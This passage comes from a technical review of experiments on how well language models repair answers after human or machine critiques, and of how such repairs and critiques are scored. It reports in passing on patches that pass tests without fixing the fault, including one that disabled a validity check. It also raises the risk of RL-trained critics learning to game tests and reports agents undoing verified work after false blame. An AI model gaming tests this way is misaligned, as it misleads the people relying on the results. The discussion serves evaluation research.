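where A is the final accuracy and r is the share of remaining errors blamed on the reviser. The shortfall then depends on how the researchers classified the errors, so the two results don't support each other independently.

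The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that the two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. The table shows the percentage that o4-mini attributed to "feedback resistance", meaning that the reviser failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100 | 100 |
| GPQA | 100 | 85.7 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.7 |
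| MMLU Pro (questions from many subjects) | 64.6 | 62.8 |

### Whether the labels show resistance

These figures, from 63 to 100%, suggest that revisers are the main obstacle, but the labels are weaker evidence than they look. The label for "not following" feedback could cover both a reviser that disregards advice and one that tries to follow it and fails. Problems beyond the model's knowledge had a separate label, with a hard mathematics problem as the example, yet o4-mini attributed every unsolved AIME problem to resistance. The distinction doesn't affect the measurement of u, because the answer stays wrong either way, but it matters for the remedy, since getting a reviser to follow feedback more closely won't help much if it lacks the ability to solve the problem.

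The paper's example of resistance is doubtful. Llama-4-Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution) and answered wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's work. The feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which followed the answer key, was to look for the crop that really started the revolution, and Llama-4-Scout answered wheat again. But the Green Revolution did begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so Llama-4-Scout was probably right and the answer key wrong. The feedback was also vague enough to fit the label for wrong or unhelpful feedback.

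Some of the percentages also come from very few questions. The 85.7% on GPQA would match six out of seven errors, and with so few, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 100% can't represent many failures either. The researchers report that two people checked 50 errors per task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. To leave 50 AIME problems unsolved between them, the two revisers would have had to fail on more than 80%, so the AIME check must have included other errors or fewer than 50. The labeling prompt included only the first five rounds, although the reviser had ten.

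The feedback was not always near-ideal. o4-mini attributed 25 to 31% of the remaining errors on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro to poor feedback. For those tasks, GPT-4.1 mini had only the final answers, not worked solutions. Trivia is also an odd test of whether the reviser can use feedback, since a critic can say little about a wrong name without giving away the right one.

A further experiment gives better evidence that revisers get stuck. The researchers had two Llama models write 25 answers per round, discarded any the models had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions, so some of the earlier failures must have come from repeating rejected answers. The models still fell short of the target. Asking the reviser whether it understands the critique can't replace such a test. Over 95% of the time, the models said they understood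 the feedback and would change their answer, but they often still got it wrong.

*Feedback Friction* shows that a critic can't guarantee a repair even when it has the correct answer. It is less convincing on how often revisers reject good advice, and it doesn't measure the ceiling set by human critiques, since no person wrote any of the feedback.

### How the critique reaches the reviser

The value of u also depends on how the experiment delivers the critique. In one test, *In-Place Feedback* used logic puzzles where the model fills in a grid of houses, names and other attributes. In the oracle condition, a program identified every wrong cell and stated its correct value, as in "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice", so the reviser only had to copy the corrections. Even so, accuracy improved much more slowly when the corrections came as a message than when an editing agent wrote them into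 the old answer and the reviser continued from there.

The researchers also compared ways of delivering critiques on mathematics (MATH-hard) and on a version of GPQA without answer choices. GPT-5-mini was given the answer and wrote critiques that suggested a fix without stating the final result. In the usual method, the reviser received the critique as a message. In the in-place method, GPT-5-mini corrected the faulty passage and removed what depended on it, and the reviser continued from the edited text. A third method made the same edit but sent the edited text as a message, with the full conversation still in view. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the last round.

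| Task and reviser | First answers | Critique as message | Edited answer as message | In-place edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma-3-4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA, Gemma-3-4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

The in-place method did best every time, but part of its lead comes from its editor, GPT-5-mini, which is a much stronger model than either reviser and did some of the revising through its edits. The middle method uses the same editor, which helps to separate this effect from that of delivery. On GPQA, the edit itself accounts for almost all of Gemma's 26-point gain over an ordinary critique and about two thirds of Qwen's 23-point gain. On MATH-hard, continuing directly from the edited text seems to matter more. Only 41% of the editor's MATH-hard edits for Gemma were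 judged appropriate, so careful human edits might do better still.

Long conversations made revisers less responsive. On the logic puzzles, the researchers measured the share of flagged cells that the reviser corrected in its next answer, which is close to u for a single correction. With ordinary messages, this share declined over ten rounds, most sharply in the second half. Showing the reviser only its latest answer and critique helped some models and hurt others. A single round is a cleaner test of whether a reviser can use a critique, because several rounds also test how it handles its own history.

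A critique's content can matter more than its format. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, gave two small models feedback on failed moves in 50 text-based games. Compared with raw error messages, feedback that gave the location of the failure, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 44 points for one model and 42 for the other. Most of the gain came from listing the alternatives. The location and value alone barely helped, and prose worked about as well as a structured data format.

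In the incomplete-feedback test in *In-Place Feedback*, Qwen's final GPQA score with ordinary messages fell from 46.0% to 15.9% when the critique identified the error but didn't suggest a fix. Small revisers like this one seem to need most of the repair spelled out. A study that forbids critics from suggesting fixes may therefore find a small gap between human and automated critiques only because the reviser can't use either.

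How well a model uses feedback also depends on the prompt around the critique. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), more detailed feedback helped GPT-5-Thinking solve puzzles under two prompting methods but steadily lowered its score under a third. An experimenter should therefore choose the revision prompt in a pilot with oracle feedback, then use it unchanged for both human and machine critiques.

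### Stronger revisers

Newer models can use some kinds of feedback almost perfectly. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer satisfies them. With feedback, the reviser was told which items its last answer had failed, while without feedback it had to decide for itself what to improve. The table shows the percentage of answers that satisfied the whole checklist.

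| Reviser | First answers | Four revisions, no feedback | One revision with feedback | Four revisions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 6.5 | 4.7 | 40.2 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 70.6 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |

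Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often got stuck in *Feedback Friction*, fixed almost everything here, probably because the feedback came from the marking scheme. For most problems, Lee and colleagues had models write the checklist from a reference answer and then corrected it by hand. A failed item can therefore specify exactly what to add, whereas a masked critique of an AIME solution still leaves the reviser with mathematics to do. Just showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the criteria, without marking which ones it had failed, raised its final score from 31.3% to 75.8%, about 70% of the gain from full feedback.

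When Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half of the checklist, models handled those items well but struggled with the others. On such tasks, a critic that lists more faults should therefore lead to better repairs, even if each comment is no more accurate. GPT-5's result shows that a model that writes better first answers isn't always better at using feedback, although the 10,000-token limit may have cut some of its answers short. A larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that a reviser uses feedback better, because small revisers have more room to improve. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they gained more than large ones from real users' comments.

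*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested stronger revisers with a design closer to that of *Feedback Friction*. It paired GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models with a teacher model that had the solution or the test results, on tasks in advanced mathematics, programming, visual puzzles and general reasoning. All the models left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro started at almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gained more from the feedback. Leaked solutions are unlikely to explain the difference, because a text search and a model judge flagged them in only 0.3% of cases.

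Klissarov and colleagues then trained revisers by reinforcement learning on conversations with the teacher, rewarding them for eventually reaching the right answer. After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mathematics problems. Ordinary training on single attempts barely improved its use of feedback. The untrained models tended to repeat their first answers, so at least part of the shortfall was a weakness that training could reduce. Chen and colleagues had shown the same with a trained reviser in 2023.

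By November 2026, at least one reviser could use exact feedback nearly every time. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models wrote proofs about whether two programs behave the same way, and a program checked the proofs and reported errors. Feedback raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4% to 79.7% across all models. If correct proofs stayed correct, the repair rate is the gain divided by the share of proofs that were wrong at first.

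| Reviser | Correct at first (%) | Correct after feedback (%) | Share of faulty proofs repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 54.5 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Luna | 40.5 | 73.5 | 55 |
| GLM | 53.0 | 79.5 | 56 |

The last column is a new calculation from the published scores. It overstates what the error reports contributed, because no condition allowed the same number of revisions without feedback. Still, the choice of reviser could change the result of a comparison between critics on these tasks. Opus rarely failed when given exact error reports, so most of its failed repairs after a human or machine critique would suggest a problem with the critique. Luna and GLM each left almost half of the faulty proofs wrong even with exact error reports.

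Telling a reviser only whether an answer is right is a much weaker test than giving it a full critique. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), this signal raised accuracy over unaided self-reflection by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1, 7.4 for GPT-4o, and amounts in between for three other models. Much of the gain came from leaving correct answers alone, which is impossible in an experiment with only faulty answers. An oracle condition meant to estimate u should therefore use full critiques, with the same limits on length and suggested fixes as the human ones.

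About 50 faulty answers are enough for a rough check. If the reviser fixes 45 of them after oracle feedback, the 95% interval for u is about 78% to 97%, which rules out a reviser that mostly ignores critiques. Someone should first read the 50 critiques and remove any that are wrong or give away the answer, since GPT-4.1 mini gave bad advice even with an answer key. If the reviser fixes only 10, it makes sense to try a different reviser or prompt before paying anyone to write critiques.

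## Scoring the repaired answers

Even with a capable reviser, the scoring method can create or hide a gap between human and machine critics. There are four common ways to score a repair.

| Method | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Whether a program works on chosen inputs | Faults on inputs that no test covers |
| Similarity to a reference | How closely the text matches an accepted answer | Good repairs that differ from the reference, and small changes that ruin an answer |
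| Flaw check | Whether a particular flaw is gone | New faults, and old ones that nobody named |
| Pairwise judge | Which of two answers a model prefers | A serious error in an otherwise better-written answer |

### Executable tests

Tests are the most objective of these methods, but a program can pass them and still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, accepts a patch if it passes the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran the projects' other tests on accepted patches from three coding tools, and 7.8% failed. They then had a model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't always an error, so they inspected 77 of the patches that differed and found 28.6% certainly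 wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are incorrect. One patch was meant to stop a mathematics library from rejecting valid points in a particular mode. It turned off the check in that mode, so the library began accepting invalid points too.

*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes the same problem in 23.73% of the failed repairs it analyzes. One repair deleted the block of code that handled an existing file, a case no test covered.

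Sometimes the tests don't run. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found that one benchmark's released code defined tests for 533 pairs of correct and buggy programs but never called them. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 buggy ones. Before scoring any repairs, an experimenter should confirm that the faulty first answers fail the tests and the reference solutions pass.

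Stronger tests can also lower the repair rate. In Farrag's study, when six current models correctly rejected a buggy program, their fixes passed the available tests 93.1% of the time, but only 85.1% on the two strongest test suites. The suites covered different programs, so some of that difference may reflect harder tasks.

Weak tests barely distort a comparison between human and machine critiques if the same share of passing repairs is wrong on each side. If that share is 11%, scores of 60% and 50% fall to 53.4% and 44.5%, and the gap shrinks by about one point. The risk is greater when the machine critic was trained by reinforcement learning on the same tests, because it may have learned to suggest changes that pass them without fixing the fault. Researchers should score such a critic with tests it did not train on.

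Tests also don't measure qualities other than correctness. In a case from *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), three repair strategies all passed the tests, but their running times differed by more than a factor of two. The two slower ones brought back a heavy dependency that the developer had deliberately removed.

### Similarity and circular references

When no program can test a text, researchers often measure how closely the revision matches a reference answer. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, show why general-purpose measures do this poorly. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams alters one character and ruins a recipe, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms alters more characters and does no harm. They therefore wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. General similarity measures and GPT-5.4 acting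 as a judge explained at most 25% of the variation in the programs' scores. In RL4F, too, the share of the gap closed depended heavily on the metric.

The comparison becomes circular when one person writes both the critique and the reference, as probably happened in RL4F. Suppose an answer has several equally serious flaws, and each critique and each reference deals with only one. A reviser that follows the person's critique will match that person's reference every time. An equally good critic working alone will lead to a match only if it picks the same flaw, which happens with probability p. The circular reference then produces a gap of

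1 − p

between two equally good critics. In Kim and colleagues' study of scientific reviews, a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the first one's points. With p at 0.25, the artificial gap would be 75 points. Real gaps should be smaller, since critiques often cover several flaws and similarity metrics give partial credit. The best remedy is to have someone else write the reference without seeing the critique.

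Checklist scoring can be circular too. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the feedback comes from the same checklist used to score the answers. Experts judged 96.1% of a sample of the items appropriate, so the checklist itself seems sound. But the best models' near-perfect scores after feedback show only that they can meet criteria once they know them. A study of critics could base its critiques on half of the items and report the scores on the other half separately.

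Using the same criteria for feedback and scoring is harmless when those criteria are the whole task. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for texts that met fixed rules, such as an exact word count and certain required words. Both the feedback and the score came from these rules, but a text that satisfies all of them is correct by definition.

### Planted errors and real complaints

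A flaw check tests only whether a known problem is gone. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend compared it with a pairwise judge in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They wanted to know why users' complaints had seemed to add so little in the study by Liu and colleagues.

OpenAI's o3 answered 500 hard requests, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic, and Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer. It reversed a cause and its effect, removed a crucial detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. Removing a detail could, for instance, turn a command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes every user. Gemini also wrote a short message for each of the 2,000 faulty answers, explaining how to fix the error in the style of a hurried user.

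The researchers also took 1,000 real cases from public collections of chatbot conversations. One model identified the users' complaints, and another removed those that reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan.

A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised every answer twice, once with the feedback and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision had dealt with the feedback.

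| Errors and reviser | Fixed without feedback (%) | Fixed with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, large reviser | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Planted, small reviser | 49.2 | 80.8 |
| Real, large reviser | 70 | 89 |
| Real, small reviser | 26 | 53 |

The figures above come from the paper's tables, where they match the results for the four kinds of error. The paper's text instead gives 42.7% and 77.9% for the small reviser on planted errors. Feedback helped considerably under either set of figures. Part of the gain came from knowing that an error existed. On a smaller sample, messages such as "Nope" raised the small reviser's rate by 10.3 points and the large one's by 3.4, about a third of the gain from full feedback.

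### When the judge prefers the unfixed answer

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions of each answer directly, this time without seeing the feedback. The first two columns below show its preferences, with ties making up the rest. The last two are limited to cases where, according to the flaw check, only the revision with feedback fixed the problem.

| Errors and reviser | Preferred with feedback (%) | Preferred without feedback (%) | Cases fixed only with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer (%) |
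|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large reviser | 27.2 | 37.8 | 205 | 54.6 |
| Planted, small reviser | 51.2 | 34.3 | 574 | 80.8 |
| Real, large reviser | 32.5 | 55.4 | 215 | 34.0 |
| Real, small reviser | 35.0 | 51.8 | 274 | 54.0 |

In three of the four settings, the judge preferred the revisions made without feedback, although they had fixed fewer flaws. This preference may be reasonable where both revisions fixed the flaw, because the reviser without feedback was free to improve anything and may have made the answer better in other ways. The last column is stronger evidence against the judge, since it is hard to justify choosing an answer that still contains the error.

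The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much these mistakes distorted the overall result. For the large reviser on real complaints, revisions without feedback led by 55.4 − 32.5 = 22.9 points. The 215 cases fixed only with feedback make up 21.5% of the total. In these, the judge preferred the unfixed answer by 62.8% to 34.0%, which added 0.215 × 28.8 = 6.2 points to that lead. If it had always chosen the fixed answer, these cases would have counted 21.5 points in favor of feedback, and feedback would have won by

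21.5 − (22.9 − 6.2) = 4.8 points

On planted errors, the same correction reduces the large reviser's lead without feedback from 10.6 points to about 2. Even a judge that recognized every repair would have found a near tie there, because in about 90% of cases the choice depended on other qualities.

This is a serious problem for gold-feedback studies because human critiques add most when they identify flaws that models can't detect, and a model judge may not detect the repairs either. The judge could therefore rate revisions based on human and machine critiques as equally good even when those based on human critiques fixed more flaws. The gap between human and machine feedback would then wrongly appear to have closed.

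### Why the judge missed the repairs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that judges and revisers miss some of the same errors. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small reviser's answers in cases where the reviser had fixed the error only with feedback. Gemini chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it had corrected the same error unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. This fits their suspicion, but some errors may also be harder for every model.

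The judge could detect most of the planted errors, however. When it compared the original answers with the corrupted ones, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for each kind of error. When it compared two rewritten answers, it probably missed the errors because the answers differed in many other ways. The researchers also had the large reviser try again on answers it had failed to fix unaided, both with and without feedback. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that version just 34.2% of the time. The judge seems to have valued an extra round of general polishing more than the correction.

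Showing the judge the feedback can help. The scoring model used by Liu and colleagues preferred the answers based on users' complaints 48% of the time when it could see the complaints, but only 19% of the time when it couldn't. But a judge that sees one critic's comments may reward an answer simply for following them. To compare human and machine critics fairly, an experimenter could check the flaws that either raised and give the judge a single list of the genuine ones, without saying who found each.

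### How reliable the flaw check is

On real complaints, the flaw check is also circular, because it measures whether the revision did what the user wanted, and only one of the two revisions had access to the user's message. If the user was mistaken, following the message could make the answer worse. The rise from 70% to 89% therefore shows that the large reviser acted on feedback, but not necessarily that its answers were better.

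Human annotators also checked a sample of the model's verdicts. Their agreement with the model, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. The 34% result depends on the verdicts on real complaints, because they determine which cases count as fixed only with feedback. If a third of those 215 cases were wrongly classified, even a perfect judge would appear to be right only about two thirds of the time. That is still well above 34%, so classification errors alone probably don't explain the result, but the exact figure is unreliable.

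The planted errors are easier to verify, and people confirmed that 92.2% of a sample of 64 did make the answer wrong. But Gemini 3 Flash introduced the errors, wrote the feedback and served as the large reviser. Because it knew what it had changed, its feedback was oracle feedback and often contained the correction. The 9.3-point gain therefore doesn't measure how much a person's own diagnosis would have helped. The pairwise choices also have no human standard, because people found the long answers too difficult to compare.

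### New faults in the repaired answer

A reviser can fix the named flaw but introduce another. The flaw check included an instruction for Gemini to look for new flaws, but the human annotators said they could not rule them out.

Laban and colleagues measured accidental damage by asking 19 models to change a document and then reverse the change, which should restore the original. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost about 3 to 6% of the content after one pair of edits and about 25% after ten, but 17 of the 19 models preserved Python files almost perfectly. These tasks required extensive changes to documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, so a single short repair should do less damage. An experimenter should still check the whole revision, especially after several rounds.

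One way to do this is to count a repair only if the new answer meets every requirement at once. Jiang and colleagues call this joint success:

J(y) = c₁(y) × c₂(y) × … × cₙ(y)

Each c is 1 if draft y meets that requirement and 0 otherwise. A summary that reaches the right length by dropping a required name scores 0. With exact feedback and up to eight revisions, average joint success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest of 19 models to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For answers without such clear rules, an experimenter can list what the first answer got right and check that the revision still gets it right.

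### Correct answers that revision spoils

Unnecessary revision can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the overall effect:

net gain = (1 − A) × R − A × H

A is the share of first answers that are correct, R is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H is the share of correct answers that it spoils. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers without any outside feedback and gained 25.5 points overall. It fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers but spoiled 19.1% of its correct ones. The gain was large only because 83% of the first answers were wrong. With the same rates and 90% of first answers correct, the result would be

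0.1 × 35.0 − 0.9 × 19.1 = −13.7 points

Final accuracy can hide this trade-off. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), one kind of feedback fixed 5 of 76 wrong answers and spoiled 3 of 124 correct ones. Another fixed 1 and spoiled none. The final scores were 126 and 125 out of 200.

A mistaken critique can lead a model to damage correct work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 models as agents by falsely blaming their finished, verified work for a later problem. The agents damaged that work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and 60.06% with MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers withheld the facts needed to refute the accusation, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a critique that the reviser can check. In a test with two of the models, a rule requiring new, checkable evidence before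 undoing verified work reduced the rate from 42% to 13%.

Farrag's study is closer to ordinary critique and repair, because the models judged short programs, explained any faults and proposed fixes. When they rejected a program labeled correct, 17.5% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run. Some of the rejections were justified, though, because 79 of the supposedly correct programs turned out to have defects. With the defective programs excluded, 28.9% of the fixes did damage, although this figure comes from only 121 fixes. The models rejected 5.9% of the programs that were still considered correct. In a batch of 100 programs with 10 faulty ones, they would therefore spoil about

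90 × 0.059 × 0.289 = 1.5

correct programs while repairing about 9 of the 10 faulty ones.

A gold-feedback study that uses only faulty answers can't measure this damage. Experimenters should mix in some correct answers, without telling the critics which ones, and report R and H separately for human and machine critiques. Suppose human critiques fix 60% of wrong answers and spoil 2% of correct ones, while machine critiques fix 62% and spoil 8%. On faulty answers alone, machine critiques lead by 2 points. But if 80% of first answers are correct, human critiques produce a net gain of 10.4 points and machine critiques only 6.0.

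## Using human critiques as the answer key

Scoring machine critiques against reference critiques takes less work than scoring repairs, because it doesn't require a reviser, a revision prompt or a way to check the new answers. This method is common where people have already written critiques for other reasons, as in code review and scientific peer review. But a low score can mean either that the machine was wrong or that the person who wrote the reference missed something.

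### Matching a critique to the key

Counting shared wording is the oldest way to measure agreement, but it often fails. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review, where developers comment on a proposed change (a pull request) before a project accepts it. A human reviewer warned that one malformed input would crash a new check, because the code looked inside the first row without confirming that it was a row. The AI tool Codex raised the same problem in different words. On scales from 0 to 100, the two comments scored 0 for shared word sequences (BLEU), 7 for ROUGE-L and 21 for shared character sequences. Comparing the comments' internal representations in a language model gave 55, which doesn't settle whether they agree.

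A model judge can recognize the same point in different words, but the researcher should decide beforehand whether the diagnosis or the fix has to match. In another pull request, a new database field limited each entry to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a field type with no limit, while Claude Code suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it. A model judge counted the two comments as the same concern, which is right for the diagnosis but not for the fix.

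Most critiques make several points, so finer methods match them one by one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, have GPT-5.5 turn each human critique into a checklist and split the machine critique into separate claims. GPT-5.5 then scores every pairing of a claim with a checklist item from 0 (unrelated or contradictory) to 1 (the same point). A program chooses the pairs with the highest total score, using each claim and each item at most once. This stops a critic from earning credit three times by rephrasing one good point. If M is the total score of the chosen pairs, a the number of machine claims and h the number of human points, then

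precision = M / a

recall = M / h

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

Precision is the share of the machine's points that are on the list, recall is the share of the list that the machine covered, and F1 combines the two.

### What an incomplete key does to the score

Suppose an answer has six flaws and the human critique lists three of them. The machine makes five points. Four identify real flaws, and two of those are on the human's list. The table compares the machine's scores against the human's list and against a complete list. It also includes an imaginary critic that finds all six flaws and nothing else.

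| Critic | Precision, human's list (%) | Precision, full list (%) | Recall, human's list (%) | Recall, full list (%) | F1, human's list (%) | F1, full list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 67 |
| Machine | 40 | 80 | 67 | 67 | 50 | 73 |
| Perfect critic | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 |

The machine found more flaws than the person but received half the person's F1. Even the perfect critic lost a third of its score for naming the three flaws the person missed. Because the human critique is the answer key, it scores 100% by definition, and no machine can outscore it. In a repair study, a machine that finds more flaws can at least exceed the human-critique ceiling.

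Precision suffers while recall doesn't, for a simple reason. Let c be the share of real flaws that the key lists. If the machine's real points are as likely to be on the list as any other flaws, then

scored precision = c × true precision = 0.5 × 80% = 40%

Gaps in the human answer key don't change the machine's recall if they reduce the counts of flaws it found and of total flaws by the same proportion, as from 4/6 to 2/3. Scored recall is too low if people and machines notice different kinds of flaws. It is too high if both notice mainly the obvious ones, because the key then omits flaws that the machine also misses.

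Training a critic to match human critiques is riskier than testing it against them, because training can reward the critic for omitting real flaws that people tend to overlook.

The best remedy is to have experts check the machine's unmatched points, without knowing who made them, and add the valid ones to the key. In the example, the key grows to five flaws. The machine found four of them, so its recall becomes 80%, and its precision also becomes 80%. The person found three, so their recall falls to 60%. Both recall figures are still too high because nobody found the sixth flaw, but the machine now correctly ranks above the person. Experts must also check the unmatched points of every critic tested later, or any new flaws it finds will count as errors.

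An easier check is to score a second person's critique against the first person's answer key. For the scientific reviewers Kim and colleagues studied, recall would be only about 25%, so a machine with the same recall would have done as well as another expert.

### Noise and gaps in code reviews

Code review offers good evidence on how reliable such keys are, because researchers have collected many human comments from public projects. *Code Review Automation* (2024) reported that about 25% of the inspected examples were noise, although the datasets' creators had already tried to filter out problems such as bot comments. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026), two researchers examined 383 random examples from a widely used set of 117,739 and found 184 (48%) unsuitable for teaching a model to write actionable comments from the changed code alone.

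These figures use different criteria, and neither is an error rate. A sound comment can still be a bad entry in the answer key if it depends on a file or conversation that the automated critic can't see, because the critic could match it only by luck.

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) introduces CuRev, a dataset of review comments edited to be clearer, shorter and more civil. Clearer comments should be easier for automated feedback to match, but rewording them can't reveal flaws that the reviewer missed.

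Those gaps can be large even when experts set out to build an answer key. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, compared a key of 136 issues in 50 pull requests with comments from 20 AI review tools. They found 41 concerns that at least three independent families of tools had raised but that were missing from the key. Manual checks of the most common ones confirmed that many were real bugs, including a security hole that five tools had reported. Others were minor points that the experts may have omitted deliberately, and tools with similar training could also raise the same false alarm.

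The key contained mistakes too. At least three of its issues were wrong or debatable. One was that a function was unimplemented, which the developer had confirmed was intentional. All the tools missed six other issues, four of which were minor style issues. Attempts to complete the key kept turning up new issues, with no sign of an end.

The formula for precision gives a rough idea of the damage. If all 41 concerns were real, the key would cover at most 136 / (136 + 41) = 77% of the known issues. Commercial tools had a median precision of 44.5% against this key, which would correspond to a true precision of about

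44.5 / 0.77 = 58%

The correction would be smaller if some of the 41 were false alarms, and larger if some of the flaws that only one or two tools reported were real.

### Turning comments into tests

The Code Review Agent Benchmark, or c-CRAB, keeps the human comments as the answer key but replaces text matching with tests. GPT-5.2 first discarded comments that didn't describe a specific, checkable problem, which reduced 1,313 comments to 595. It then wrote a test for each remaining comment. Each test had to fail on the original code and pass after the developers had addressed the comment, and 481 did. Finally, a coding agent tried to fix the code using only the human comment. If its fix didn't pass the test within a set number of attempts, the researchers dropped the comment, which left 234.

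The benchmark scores a review tool by having the same agent revise the code using the tool's comments, then counting the tests that now pass. Of the 234 tests, 42 run the code and 192 inspect its text, for example by looking for a particular function.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests that run the code (% passed) | Tests that inspect the text (% passed) | All tests (% passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
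| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1 | 30.7 | 32.1 |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0 | 23.4 | 24.8 |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1 | 19.8 | 23.1 |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 20.1 |
| Human | 1.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The human comments score 100% because the researchers kept only the tests that the agent had passed with them. Before that last step, the agent had passed only 234 of the 481 tests with the human comments, or 49%. The researchers dropped the other 247 so that a later failure would reflect a bad review instead of a weak agent. But they never tried the tools' comments on those 247, and some might have worked. The 68-point gap between people and Claude Code therefore comes partly from removing the cases where human comments failed.

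The ranking of the tools should also be read with care. Three of the four tie on the tests that run the code, with 16 passes out of 42, so most of the differences come from tests that inspect the text. Such a test can reject any solution other than the human reviewer's. In the database example, it checks for the unlimited field type by name, so another good fix would fail. The benchmark also doesn't penalize extra comments. With Claude Code's 1,336 comments, the agent passed 75 tests, or about 6 per hundred comments. With Codex's 324 comments, it passed 47, or about 15 per hundred. The results don't include a run in which the agent revised the code without comments, so some of the passes may not be due to the reviews.

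Tests solve the problem of wording, but they leave the answer key just as incomplete. To see what it was missing, Zhang and colleagues had two people read all 92 comments that the tools made on six of the pull requests. The readers judged 77 of them (84%) useful. The tools commented less often than people on design, documentation and maintainability, and more often on unusual inputs and missing tests. Their low pass rates therefore reflect both missed problems and a tendency to comment on different kinds of problems than people do.

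### Scoring without a key

Another response is to drop the answer key and have a model judge the critique directly. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) did this in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, which compares single AI reviewers with teams of them. They thought that scoring against flawed human comments would unfairly penalize good machine ones. Their judges rated each comment from 1 to 10 for conciseness, clarity and relevance, classified it as accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, and checked whether it asked for a change to the code.

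This avoids penalizing a critic for finding something new. In the example with six flaws, a good judge would accept all four of the machine's real points. But none of the five measures counts the flaws a critique misses, so a short, clear and correct remark about a trivial problem could get top marks even if the critique misses a serious bug. The judge may also accept a false criticism that sounds plausible, particularly if the judge makes the same mistakes as the critic.

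People can also judge critiques without an answer key. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) used 280 requests from a website where programmers ask for code reviews. For each request, four judges ranked a comment by GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside the three human comments with the most votes, without being told who had written which. They ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo's comments significantly higher than the human ones, even above the answers the programmers had accepted.

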